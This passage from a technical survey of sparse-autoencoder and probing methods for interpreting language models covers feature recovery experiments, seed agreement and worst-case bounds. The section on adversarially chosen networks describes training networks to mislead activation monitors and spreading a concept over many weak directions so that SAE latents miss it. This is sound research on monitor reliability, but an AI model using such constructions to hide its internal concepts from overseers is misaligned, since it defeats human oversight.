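The guarantee holds at any sample size, no matter how the label depends on the latents, so it is uniform and needs no minimum signal condition. But it covers only false discoveries, so the method may miss any number of relevant latents. At a target of 10%, the method also can't select fewer than ten latents, because the ratio would be too high, so it normally returns nothing if a concept depends on a single latent.

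Enkhbayar used knockoffs to select SAE latents that predict sentiment in 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The SAE for Pythia-70M had 32,768 latents, and he kept the 512 with the highest average activation. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected 129 of these, with a score threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 latents scored −0.158 or less.

The guarantee requires knowing the distribution of the latents. Nobody does, so Enkhbayar substitutes a normal distribution with an estimated covariance matrix. Enkhbayar states this assumption in the abstract but claims in the introduction that the method doesn't assume normality. A normal distribution fits SAE latents poorly because they are often exactly zero, while a normally distributed copy almost never is. Two of the ten highest-scoring latents are active on only 5% and 7% of sentences. Swapping one of these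 with its copy would be easy to notice, so the 10% limit is at best approximate here.

Even an exact guarantee would limit only the average share of false discoveries over repeated datasets. Enkhbayar suggests reporting that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false, but the share in a particular selection can be higher. The definition of irrelevance also covers only the 512 candidates, so a selected latent may be a stand-in for one of the 32,256 that he excluded beforehand.

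His conclusion that about 75% of the examined latents carry no signal for the task doesn't follow, because the method doesn't limit how many relevant latents it misses. He also reports that the average score of the selected latents is 5.4 times the typical size of the rejected scores. Splitting scores at a threshold always produces some gap, and normally distributed noise split at its top quarter would give a ratio of about 2. The strongly negative scores of the latents he describes as misleading may also be noise, because under the method's assumptions irrelevant latents have negative scores half the time.

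### Whether the network uses the selected neurons

A correct selection shows that a neuron is statistically related to a label. Finding out whether the network uses the neuron requires changing its value and observing the effect. Gurnee and colleagues set their context neurons to zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing one neuron raised the loss on French passages by 8% on average and left the loss in other contexts nearly unchanged. Together, these results are good evidence that the model uses the neuron for French. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing a single neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

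The result was different for neurons that probes had found to predict a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to classify people by these properties, removing individual neurons had very little effect. They suggest that the model may have computed the fact earlier, so that the neurons merely respond to it, or that other neurons carry the same information.

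Redundancy makes both the probe and the intervention unreliable. If two neurons carry the same information, a sparse probe needs only one of them and may leave out the other, even if the network uses both. Removing just one from the network may change nothing, because the other remains. To find redundant neurons, Gurnee and colleagues recommend repeatedly removing the selected neurons from the probe's candidates and fitting it again. Removing all the neurons found this way from the network at once would be a better test. If performance still doesn't change, the network probably doesn't need any of them for that task.

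## What trained sparse autoencoders recover in experiments

The hand calculations for absorption and hedging involve only a few features. To study hundreds or thousands, researchers generate activations from a known dictionary, train an SAE on them and compare the learned directions with the true ones. Nobody knows the true directions for a language model, so researchers compare trained SAEs with partly random ones or with each other.

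### Thousands of independent features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them, without noise. The features occurred independently, so the data contained no hierarchy that could cause absorption. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching the data.

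Korznikov and colleagues tested TopK, Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU sparse autoencoders. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch of inputs, so an input can have more or fewer than 20 active latents. JumpReLU learns the thresholds above which its latents become active.

In the simplest setting, every feature occurs in 0.625% of inputs. In a second setting, frequencies range from about one input in 300,000 to 6% of inputs, imitating the many rare features in language models. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso in which features are correlated.

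| SAE | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, varying frequencies | Average best cosine similarity, SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% | 0.64 |
| BatchTopK | 3 features of 3,200 | 7–9% | 0.32 |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% | 0.44 |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% | 0.31 |

TopK's advantage over BatchTopK is striking because the two designs are so similar. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter constraint allows fewer alternative solutions. That may be right, but the advantage does not come from matching the exact number of active features in the data. That number varies by input, mostly between 11 and 29, so TopK's fixed count of 20 is wrong for most inputs.

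The three SAEs that failed when the features had equal frequencies explained about 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues describe this as reasonably strong reconstruction, but the data contain no noise, so a perfect SAE would explain all the variance. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the uniqueness theorems, which assume exact or nearly exact reconstruction. But it is evidence against treating a figure like 67% as a sign that an SAE has found the features.

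TopK's success is only in recovering directions. The quantity $s\log(m/s)$ from compressed sensing is about 102 here, slightly more than the number of dimensions, so even someone who knew the true dictionary might be unable to tell which features are active.

When features varied in frequency, the SAEs recovered almost only the most common ones. If the 43% that TopK recovered were exactly the most common, its cutoff would be a frequency of about one input in 1,100. On the same assumption, the cutoff for the other three designs would be roughly one in 35. Recovering the remaining features would lower TopK's loss only slightly, because the rarest 57% account for only about 1.4% of all feature occurrences. Frequency seems to matter here much as the size of a coefficient does in sparse regression. More data might bring any particular rare feature above the cutoff, but others would remain below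 it.

Reconstruction was still some guide to which SAE was better. On SynthSAEBench with 20 active latents, the four designs ranked the same by explained variance as by similarity to the true features. TopK ranked first on both, with an explained variance of 0.90.

### Near-perfect reconstruction without recovery

Open problem MAIS-O43 in Levine's research agenda specifies an experiment to find out when an SAE recovers the true features and when it merges them. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, ran part of the experiment as specified and all of it with a faster optimiser.

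The data come from 256 features, each a random direction in 64 dimensions. Each feature occurs on one input in 32, so about eight are active at a time, with strengths between 1 and 2. The features form 128 pairs, and in a fraction $\gamma$ of the pairs the second feature occurs only with the first. The SAE uses a ReLU and an L1 penalty, and Plascencia trained it on 262,144 activations. The full experiment covers 165 combinations of $\gamma$, the penalty $\lambda$ and the number of latents, each with 20 random initialisations.

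Recovery means that each of the 256 features has its own latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 between them (an angle of at most about 18°). A merge is a latent that nearly equals a positive combination of two features but is not close to either one.

Under the original protocol, which computes each update from all the training data, Plascencia completed ten of the 165 combinations, or 200 fits. None recovered the dictionary and none contained a merge. Of 51,200 possible matches between a true feature and a latent, 215 occurred, mostly in the one setting with 512 latents. (The paper's conclusion that every learned direction stays away from every true feature is therefore too strong.)

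The reconstructions were nearly perfect, with errors of at most about a thousandth of the activations' squared length. But for a typical feature, the best cosine similarity with any latent was between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the setting. Random directions would score about 0.34 with 256 latents, so training moved the dictionary towards the features but left it far from matching them. Plascencia calls this outcome the diffuse phase.

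Doubling the number of updates barely changed the typical similarity, from 0.727 to 0.729, in the setting with the best alignment among those with 256 latents. Training on small random batches, as practitioners do, reached 0.739 in the same setting and was 64 times faster. Plascencia used this optimiser to run all 165 combinations. None of the 3,300 fits recovered the dictionary or contained a merge, although 1,100 of them had only 128 latents and so could not have recovered 256 features. In the best setting, 4.6% of features had a match.

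The SAEs may have failed because too many latents were active. The learned codes had between 75 and 123 active latents on average, more than the number of dimensions, although some of these may be negligible because any value above $10^{-8}$ counts as active. With that many active latents, an SAE can reconstruct the activations without finding any features.

A rough calculation suggests that the loss itself favours such a solution. Suppose that no pairs are nested. The true codes then have an average L1 norm of $8 \times 1.5 = 12$. An SAE could instead ignore the features and use 64 perpendicular directions and their opposites, which reconstruct every activation exactly with an average L1 norm of about 27. At the strongest penalty tested, $\lambda = 0.01$, the two options cost

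$$0.01 \times 12 = 0.12 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.01 \times 27 = 0.27 .$$

The true dictionary has a lower total loss only if its reconstruction loss stays below the difference of 0.15, which is about 1.6% of the loss from reconstructing nothing. At the weakest penalty, $\lambda = 0.0001$, the limit is 0.016%.

A one-step encoder is unlikely to be that accurate. If it projects an activation onto the true directions, the other active features add an error of about 0.54 to each reading, while the true strengths lie between 1 and 2. The dense solution may therefore have a lower loss than the true dictionary paired with any one-step encoder. If so, longer training would probably not help. Plascencia lists the encoder, the number of features, the finite sample and the optimiser as possible causes, but does not decide between them. Starting some runs at the true dictionary would help to do so.

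These results don't rule out recovery. For eight active features out of 256, $s\log(m/s)$ is about 28, well below the 64 dimensions, so an iterative algorithm given the true dictionary should find most of the codes. Plascencia tested only a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty, and a TopK autoencoder found almost every feature in the simplest setting that Korznikov and colleagues tested.

No setting came close to recovering all 256 features, so it matters little that the strict criterion would count a run with 255 good matches as a failure. Even at a threshold of 0.90, the best setting under the original protocol recovered an average of 34.

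The absence of merges is harder to interpret. Theory predicts merging for two nested features when the codes are optimal, but these SAEs had 256 features and their codes were far from optimal. A latent that mixes three or more features also doesn't count as a merge. Raising $\gamma$ both ties the nested features to their parents and makes them rarer, from one input in 32 to one in 1,024, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

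Plascencia drew the dictionary once and reused it throughout. Since none of the 200 original fits succeeded, he calculates with 95% confidence that the probability of recovery is below about 1.5%. But this bound applies to new initialisations in the same settings, not to new dictionaries. The experiment examined eleven members of a model class, one for each value of $\gamma$, with many runs on each.

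### Solving for each code separately

An SAE's encoder learns from the combinations of features that occur in its training data. An algorithm that solves a separate optimisation problem for each activation depends only on the dictionary, so new combinations should not make it less accurate. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this difference.

The experiment again used random directions and more features than dimensions. In the training data, whenever feature 1 was active, the other active features came from the first half of the feature list. In the test data, they came from the second half. The task was to tell whether feature 1's strength exceeded 0.5. A classifier can do well in training by relying on the features that usually appear with feature 1, but this shortcut fails on the new combinations.

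The experiment compared several ways of finding the codes:

- The SAE's own encoder computes the code in one step.
- FISTA, an iterative algorithm for the L1 problem, computes it from the SAE's learned dictionary.
- FISTA computes it from the true dictionary, which gives an upper bound on what is achievable.
- A classical method, DL-FISTA, learns its own dictionary by alternating between improving the codes and improving the directions.

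With the true dictionary, FISTA worked at every size from 50 to 10,000 features. The average correlation between its codes and the true ones was at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and at least 0.83 on new ones. On new combinations, a classifier trained on the codes was about 97% accurate. These results agree with the uniform guarantee for L1 minimisation with a well-conditioned dictionary.

Replacing the SAE's encoder with FISTA while keeping the dictionary brought no meaningful improvement, even when FISTA started from the SAE's code. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck, because many of its directions are substantially wrong.

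The swap shows that better inference can't make up for a wrong dictionary, but the SAE's encoder might still do poorly with a correct one. Better inference helped in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, where the learned dictionary was already good, so which component limits recovery depends on the dictionary.

More training data helped DL-FISTA, the classical method, but not the SAEs. With 100 features in 47 dimensions and ten active at a time, DL-FISTA's correlation rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 by 1,000 samples. SAE codes were worse than a linear probe on the raw activations at every sample size.

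With up to 500 features, the classical method was 92% accurate on new combinations, compared with 83% for the linear probe, but with 10,000 features its correlation with the true codes fell to about 0.3. Its scores on familiar and new combinations stayed close, which suggests that the dictionary caused the drop, not the unfamiliar combinations.

The linear probe's weakness has a theoretical explanation. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite a result by Garg, Kleinberg and Peng on how many dimensions a network needs for linear readings to recover its features. For a million features with 100 active at a time, the formula gives roughly 20,000 dimensions, while iterative sparse coding needs about 920. Both figures omit constant factors, but a typical activation has 4,096 entries, which falls between them.

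On language models, the comparison is limited to prediction. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers on eight text datasets, using activations from Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries with 16,384 directions. The average accuracy was 95.8% for DL-FISTA, 95.6% for the raw activations and 94.6% for a TopK SAE. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, the three were within 0.2 percentage points of one another. In these tests, iterative inference was practical at this scale and slightly more useful than the SAE. The tests don't cover new combinations of concepts, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations in natural text, and they can't establish whether the directions are true features.

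### Partly random autoencoders as a baseline

When researchers can't check the features directly, they often cite good scores on standard tests as evidence that an SAE has found something real. Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE scores if training can't choose its features freely. They trained three restricted versions of each SAE:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random initial directions, while the encoder learns as usual.
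- A soft-frozen decoder can move its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- A frozen encoder keeps random weights, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.

The table gives results, averaged over three seeds, for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and 160 active at a time, trained on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Probing accuracy is the accuracy of classifiers that use only the best one or five latents. The editing score measures whether changing latents alters one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

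| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE also scored nearly as high as the fully trained one on interpretability. In a test like Cui and colleagues', a language model's predictions from descriptions of the latents were 88% accurate for the soft-frozen SAE and 90% accurate for the fully trained one, compared with 50% for guessing.

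Korznikov and colleagues overstate these results when they say that the baselines match trained SAEs. They take the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline is best on all of them. Across two language models and several layers and designs, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that point. In this model's 2,304 dimensions, a random starting point is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so each latent can still reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 to a feature.

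A tighter constraint partly answers this objection. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, a latent that starts perpendicular to a feature can reach a similarity of only 0.31 with it. Even under this severe restriction, the editing score fell only slightly, from 0.73 to 0.68, as did the accuracy with one latent, from 0.66 to 0.64.

Interpretability and probing scores depend on which inputs activate a latent, which the encoder determines. Two of the three baselines still train the encoder. Their high scores show that a latent can respond to a recognisable concept even if its decoder direction is mostly random. This is evidence against inferring true directions from these tests, but it doesn't show that the fully trained SAE's directions are wrong. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their work as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general.

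### Agreement between random seeds

If the true dictionary is unique, two SAEs that disagree can't both have found it. Researchers can check agreement on any network by training the SAE twice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found substantial differences between SAEs when only the random seed changed.

If two SAEs overlap by 30%, the low figure that Song and colleagues cite, and the network has exactly as many features as each SAE has latents, then at least one of the SAEs must miss 35% of the features or more. Any feature that both SAEs recover appears in both dictionaries, so they can have at most 30% of the features in common. Their shares of recovered features therefore add up to at most 130%, an average of 65% each.

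If the network has many more features than the SAEs have latents, the same overlap is weaker evidence that their latents are wrong. Two SAEs with 16,000 latents each could find different random selections from 50,000 true features. They would share about 32% of their latents, even though every latent matched a true feature. Disagreement therefore proves that at least one dictionary is not the complete set of true features, but not that any particular latent is wrong.

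Some disagreement between runs may also arise because training settles on arbitrary directions within the same space. According to Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that change between seeds contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in low-dimensional subspaces that do reappear from run to run. A parent and child feature that always occur in a fixed hierarchy would behave similarly, since the data determine the plane they span but not the child's direction within it.

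Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the objective can lead every run to the same absorbed dictionary. The usual threshold can also count an absorbed latent as a match. Paulo and Belrose counted directions as matching from a cosine similarity of 0.7, and later work follows them, but a latent exactly halfway between two perpendicular features has a similarity of 0.707 with each. In the parent and child example, suppose one SAE has the true dictionary and another has absorbed the parent into the child's latent. The four comparisons between their encoder and decoder directions each give either 1 or 0.707, so the two SAEs would count as sharing both features even though the second is wrong.

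### More data and reproducibility

SAEs may disagree because they have seen too little data. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs of four designs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations from three language models, and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. They matched latents one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. A latent had a counterpart if both matchings chose the same partner, and it counted as shared if both cosine similarities also exceeded 0.7. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B.

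| SAE | Activations | With a counterpart | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Having a counterpart is, on its own, weak evidence that two latents respond to the same thing. In one pair with moderate similarity, one latent responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with high similarity, both responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs.

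Reconstruction levelled off much earlier than agreement did. One ReLU SAE preserved 99.3% of the language model's predictive performance after training on 5 million activations and 99.5% after 500 million. A researcher who trained only until reconstruction levelled off would therefore stop long before the features had settled.

The share of reproducible features rises steadily with data, as one would expect if the SAEs were approaching a common solution. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs must approach one in the limit if training reaches the minimum and all minimisers have the same features. The second condition is identifiability, which is the point in dispute, so we can't tell from the theorem whether the share would keep rising to 100%.

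The rise is harder to interpret because Ghosh and colleagues' description of the training is inconsistent. They report that they used each activation once, in batches of 2,048, and also that the number of training steps was the same for all amounts of data. Both can't be true, because 5 million activations fill about 2,400 batches and 500 million fill about 244,000. The SAEs with more data may therefore also have trained for longer.

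The runs also seem to have started from the same random weights. In two of three published examples, the matched latents have the same position in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely with independent starts. A shared start can raise agreement whether or not the latents match true features. If two latents, one from each run, both end with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to their shared starting direction and otherwise move in unrelated ways, their similarity to each other is $0.85^2 \approx 0.72$, enough to count as a match. In one SAE that Korznikov and colleagues examined, most directions were still close to their starting points after 5% of training, when explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end. A shared start doesn't obviously explain why agreement grows with data, but the percentages might be lower with independent starts.

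### Agreement across widths and datasets

Comparing SAEs of different widths or trained on different data is a harder test than changing the seed, because the SAEs share less. Peng and colleagues, who argue for atomic features, found that about 70% of directions persisted across widths. When they instead compared which texts activated the latents, counting a correlation of at least 0.7 as a match, 60% persisted for one embedding model and 66% for the other.

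One comparison of datasets split the sources by whether they came from Wikipedia, and another split them at random. Excluding ambiguous matches barely changed the overlap, which went from 26–59% to 25–57%.

Again, a latent could meet the match threshold of 0.7 and still be a mixture of features. One latent in an SAE with 4,096 latents responded to mathematical transforms, the Transformers film franchise and electrical transformers. The SAE with 131,072 latents had separate latents for these meanings. Peng and colleagues interpret such latents as "molecules", mixtures of true features that save space in a small SAE and split into separate latents in larger ones.

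One known hierarchy used as an outside standard sorted words by their first letters. In an SAE with 512 latents, a latent for words that start with "a" was active on 96% of words that start with "ab". In an SAE with 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent was active on only 24% of them and a separate latent was active on 87%, which looks like absorption. In much larger SAEs, the general feature returned.

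The return may be due more to sparsity than to width. Peng and colleagues allowed 32 active latents in the smallest SAEs and 128 in the largest. The dip disappeared when they allowed 128 in the smaller SAEs too. That fits the finding of *Sparse but Wrong* that too few active latents produce wrong features. Someone who compares SAEs of different widths at one badly chosen sparsity level could therefore find the same wrong features in all of them.

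## Whether recovery survives when the network is chosen adversarially

The experiments so far used randomly drawn dictionaries or networks from ordinary training, none chosen to make the methods fail. A worst-case guarantee must also hold for the network in its class on which the methods do worst. The difficulty of meeting that requirement depends on who or what picks the network, and when.

### Three adversaries

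In the mildest adversarial case, $\theta$ has a fixed value that is hard to recover, such as one with a very small coefficient, but that value doesn't depend on the method or the sample size. A pointwise guarantee covers this case, although the researcher can't tell whether she has enough data.

The second adversary is a training process that drifts towards networks the method gets wrong. This could happen by accident, because, as Levine points out, several algorithms can fit the same training data and we don't know which one training selects. It could also happen through selection, for example if developers keep adjusting a model until a probe stops flagging it. The network then changes over time, giving a sequence $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$, and a pointwise guarantee doesn't apply because it assumes that $\theta$ stays fixed while data accumulate. The error is guaranteed to vanish along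 every sequence in a region only if the guarantee is uniform over that region.

The third adversary is a designer who picks the network last, knowing the method and the sample size. Researchers have trained networks to mislead monitors that read their activations, so this is a practical concern. A uniform guarantee over a class $\Theta$ still holds if the designer stays inside $\Theta$, but she has no reason to, so the guarantee has to cover every network she can build.

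| Adversary | When it fixes the network | What the guarantee has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | before any data | each $\theta$ in $\Theta$, with its own $N_0$ |
| Training | repeatedly, while data accumulate | every sequence in the region training can reach, with one $N_0$ |
| Designer | after the method and $N$ are known | every network she can build, inside $\Theta$ or not |

An adversary may also choose the inputs. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows how many more dimensions this requires when a linear map reads the features. For a fixed set of $k$ active features out of $m$, about $k \log m$ dimensions are enough for accurate readings with high probability. A guarantee for every set of $k$ features at once needs a number of dimensions that grows with $k^2$. Ignoring logarithms, going from 10 to 100 active features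 multiplies the required dimensions by 10 in the first case and by 100 in the second.

### Two networks with the same activations

Some worst cases don't depend on the sample size at all. Let network A contain the strict parent and child from before, with "Romance language" along $\varphi_1$ and "French" along the perpendicular direction $\varphi_2$, both of strength 1. Network B has a feature for Romance languages other than French along $\varphi_1$, and its feature for French lies along

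$$d_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(\varphi_1 + \varphi_2)$$

with strength $\sqrt2$. Both networks produce the activation $\varphi_1$ on Spanish text and $\varphi_1 + \varphi_2$ on French text.

A method that sees only activations has no way to tell A from B, so it reports the same direction $\hat d$ for French in both. The true directions are 45° apart. By the triangle inequality for angles,

$$\angle(\hat d, \varphi_2) + \angle(\hat d, d_2) \;\ge\; 45^\circ ,$$

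and at least one of the two errors is 22.5° or more. The direction halfway between them achieves exactly 22.5° for both. Randomising doesn't help, because the expected errors still add up to at least 45°. The designer doesn't even need to know the method. If she tosses a coin to decide between A and B, every method has an expected error of at least 22.5°.

An angle of 22.5° corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.92, so at a recovery threshold of 0.95, every method fails on at least one of the networks with probability at least 1/2. At a threshold of 0.9, the halfway direction counts as a success for both networks, although it isn't the French direction in either. A wide SAE could also include $\varphi_1$, $\varphi_2$ and $d_2$ as separate latents. It would get a perfect score on either network, because the usual score doesn't penalize extra latents, but a user still couldn't tell which latent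 for French was the right one.

An SAE with an L1 penalty selects $d_2$ because it has the lower training loss, so its answer is correct for network B but off by 45° for network A. Any preference built into the training objective will have this effect for some pair of networks.

A broader class increases the worst-case error. The direction of $\varphi_2 + t\varphi_1$ fits the same activations with non-negative codes for every $t \le 1$, including negative values. These directions range from 45° to almost 180° away from $\varphi_1$, so if the class contains all of them, the worst-case error is at least 67.5°, half the width of that range.

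### Networks that are almost indistinguishable

Real networks will rarely match exactly. Le Cam's method, which Verzelen uses for some of his bounds on sparse regression, extends the argument to pairs that differ slightly. Let TV be the total variation distance between the distributions of $N$ activations from the two networks, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If the true directions are an angle $\Delta$ apart, every method has an expected error of at least

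$$\frac{\Delta}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

on one of the two networks. The factor $1 - \mathrm{TV}$ is the probability that the two distributions share, and on that shared part the two errors still add up to at least $\Delta$.

If French occurs without the general feature on a share $q$ of inputs, network A produces $\varphi_2$ alone on those inputs, while network B still produces a multiple of $d_2$. A sample without any such input can't distinguish the networks, so $1 - \mathrm{TV}$ is at least $(1-q)^N$. If $q$ is one in a million, the bound on the error falls from 20.4° with 100,000 activations to 8.3° with a million and practically zero with ten million, so the natural rarity of these inputs can only delay recovery.

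A designer who knows the sample size $N$ can set the exception rate $q$ to $1/N$. The bound then stays at about 8.3° for every large sample size, even though each network would be recoverable with more data. A training process has the same effect if it makes the exceptions rarer as fast as the researcher collects data.

### The minimax risk of dictionary learning

Comparing two networks is enough to prove that a method fails, but it reveals little about how the error depends on the number of features. *On the Minimax Risk of Dictionary Learning* (Jung, Eldar and Görtz, 2015) derives lower bounds on the worst-case error of any method that learns a dictionary from noisy activations, however much computation it uses. The proof constructs a large set of dictionaries that lie a fixed distance apart but generate similar data. A method with a small worst-case error could identify which dictionary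 produced the data, but Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, limits how often any method can do that.

Suppose every set of $s$ features is equally likely to be active, their strengths are uncorrelated with mean zero and equal variance, and the dictionary satisfies restricted isometry of order $s$ with a distortion of at most one half. For large samples, the squared error summed over all $m$ directions is then at least about

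$$\frac{m^2}{1600 \cdot \mathrm{SNR} \cdot N},$$

where SNR is the average squared length of the signal divided by that of the noise. Keeping the total error constant therefore takes four times as many activations when the number of features doubles.

The bound holds even if the learner knows the distribution of the codes and knows that the true dictionary lies close to a given one. The proof also assumes the learner is given every true code. The bound therefore reflects roughly how hard it is to average out noise, and leaves out the difficulty of finding the codes.

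For an SAE of realistic size (65,536 features), with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 and a million activations, the lower bound on the typical error is only about 0.4° per direction. Practical methods may need far more data. Jung and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which the L1 objective needs on the order of $m^3 n$ samples to have a local minimum near the true dictionary. But they also analyse a simple procedure for square dictionaries close to the identity, with all non-zero strengths equal to $\pm 1$. It rounds each coordinate of an activation to −1, 0 or 1, then averages the activations assigned to each feature. When noise is strong relative to the signal but small enough for the rounding to work, the procedure's error matches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

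The most important assumption is that all sets of $s$ active features are equally likely. It means every feature often occurs without any given other one, which excludes pairs like A and B. Within this class, a shortage of activations seems unlikely to explain the failures of SAEs. Once the class includes A and B, the worst-case error is at least 22.5° regardless of the amount of data.

### From regression coefficients to weak latents

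Many SAEs set weak activations of a latent to exactly zero, much as sparsity-tuned estimators do with small regression coefficients. The maximal risk of those estimators diverges, and the argument that the same holds for SAEs is partly exact and partly only an analogy.

Take a single latent whose direction $\varphi$ is known and perpendicular to all others. Its reading of one activation is

$$\langle \varphi, y \rangle = x + \sigma w,$$

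where $x$ is the true strength, $w$ is standard normal noise and $\sigma$ is the noise level. This is the problem of estimating one coefficient with a standard error of $\sigma$ instead of $1/\sqrt N$. Suppose that, as $\sigma$ shrinks, an encoder returns zero with probability tending to one whenever the feature is absent. Leeb and Pötscher's proof then carries over exactly. The encoder also misses a feature of strength $u\sigma$ with probability tending to one, its squared error divided by $\sigma^2$ tends to at least $u^2$, and since $u$ can be any positive number, the maximal scaled risk diverges.

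The signal-to-noise ratio $1/\sigma^2$ therefore takes the place of the sample size. More activations don't help, because each has its own code and counts as a single observation of it. A statistician can collect more data, but the noise level in a trained network is fixed, so the limit $\sigma \to 0$ is never reached. The noise also consists largely of other features and need not be normal, and the SAE has to learn the direction from data.

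Users need to know the size of the effect at a fixed noise level σ. Suppose an SAE with 65,536 latents may have at most 64 false activations per input on average. Each latent can then be wrongly active on about 0.1% of inputs, which requires a cutoff of 3.1σ. A feature of strength 2σ passes this cutoff only 14% of the time. If the encoder leaves values above the cutoff unchanged, its expected squared error is largest for a feature of strength 2.9σ, at about $5.4\sigma^2$. Without a cutoff, the expected squared error would be $\sigma^2$. With 16 million latents and the same limit of 64 false activations, the cutoff rises to 4.5σ and the worst error to about $11\sigma^2$. Widening the SAE thus raises the cutoff much as a growing sample does for BIC or Hodges' estimator.

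The argument doesn't cover TopK, which keeps $k$ latents active even when fewer than $k$ features are present. It also applies only to the codes, not the learned directions. If the noise is the same in all directions, the average of the activations that pass the cutoff still points along $\varphi$, so the SAE could learn the direction correctly and still miss most of the feature's weak occurrences.

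No published theorem seems to extend Leeb and Pötscher's result to SAEs. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) connects the two literatures by citing Zou's work on the oracle property of the adaptive lasso. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* is closer in substance, but its bounds on code error concern the dictionary and the SAE's mapping, not tuning to sparsity.

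If the SAE's dictionary is already fixed, a designer could exploit the cutoff by spreading a concept over 100 of the dictionary's perpendicular directions, each at a strength of 0.5σ. In 63% of the inputs that contain the concept, none of the 100 latents is active. A linear probe can still detect the concept by summing the 100 raw readings. The sum averages 50σ when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, with a standard deviation of 10σ, so a probe with its threshold at 25σ errs on only 0.6% of inputs. The user could counter the designer by retraining the SAE after the network has been altered, because the concept now has a strength of 5σ along a single new direction.

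### Restricting the class

One response to networks A and B is to exclude one of them by bounding coherence. The two directions in network B have an inner product of 0.71, so any bound below 0.71 excludes it. If the inputs that contain only the general feature determine its direction $\varphi_1$, then a coherence of at most $\mu$ means the direction for French must be within $\arcsin\mu$ of perpendicular to $\varphi_1$. For $\mu = 0.1$, the worst-case error is then only 5.7°.

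Requiring varied supports instead rules out network A, which violates the condition on supports in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* because no two inputs share only the French feature. Network B satisfies that condition, and the absorbed dictionary also passes the local isometry test, with a distortion of 0.71, below the required 1. Since coherence can rule out B, each restriction gives a unique answer, but the two answers contradict each other. We can't determine from the activations which restriction is true of the network.

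Variation in feature strength limits tilt in only one direction. If French is sometimes ten times as strong as the general feature and codes are non-negative, its direction can tilt at most 5.7° towards $\varphi_1$ without spoiling the reconstruction. It can still tilt away by any amount, although an L1 penalty discourages that. A minimum signal condition doesn't help here because both features are already strong and there is no noise, but it does help against small coefficients that arise naturally.

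Outside information can also narrow the class, but the result depends on how one uses it. Tang and colleagues suggest tying a latent to the average activation over inputs with a given label. For French texts that average is $\varphi_1 + \varphi_2$, which points along $d_2$. The difference between the French and Spanish averages is $\varphi_2$ instead, so the same labels can support either network.

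### Interventions and weights

Networks A and B agree on every activation, so any difference between them must lie in the rest of the network. Suppose the next layer of A reads "Romance language" as $\langle\varphi_1, y\rangle$. The next layer of B computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\langle \varphi_1 - \varphi_2,\, y\rangle\big) + \langle \varphi_2, y\rangle ,$$

which adds up "other Romance language" and "French". Both read "French" as $\langle\varphi_2, y\rangle$. The table compares the two on the natural activations and on one that only an intervention can produce.

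| Activation | Source | "Romance" in A | "Romance" in B | "French" in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\varphi_1$ | Spanish text | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $\varphi_1 + \varphi_2$ | French text | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\varphi_2$ | French text with $\varphi_1$ removed | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Removing $\varphi_1$ from the activation on a French text distinguishes the networks. Reading the weights of the next layer would too.

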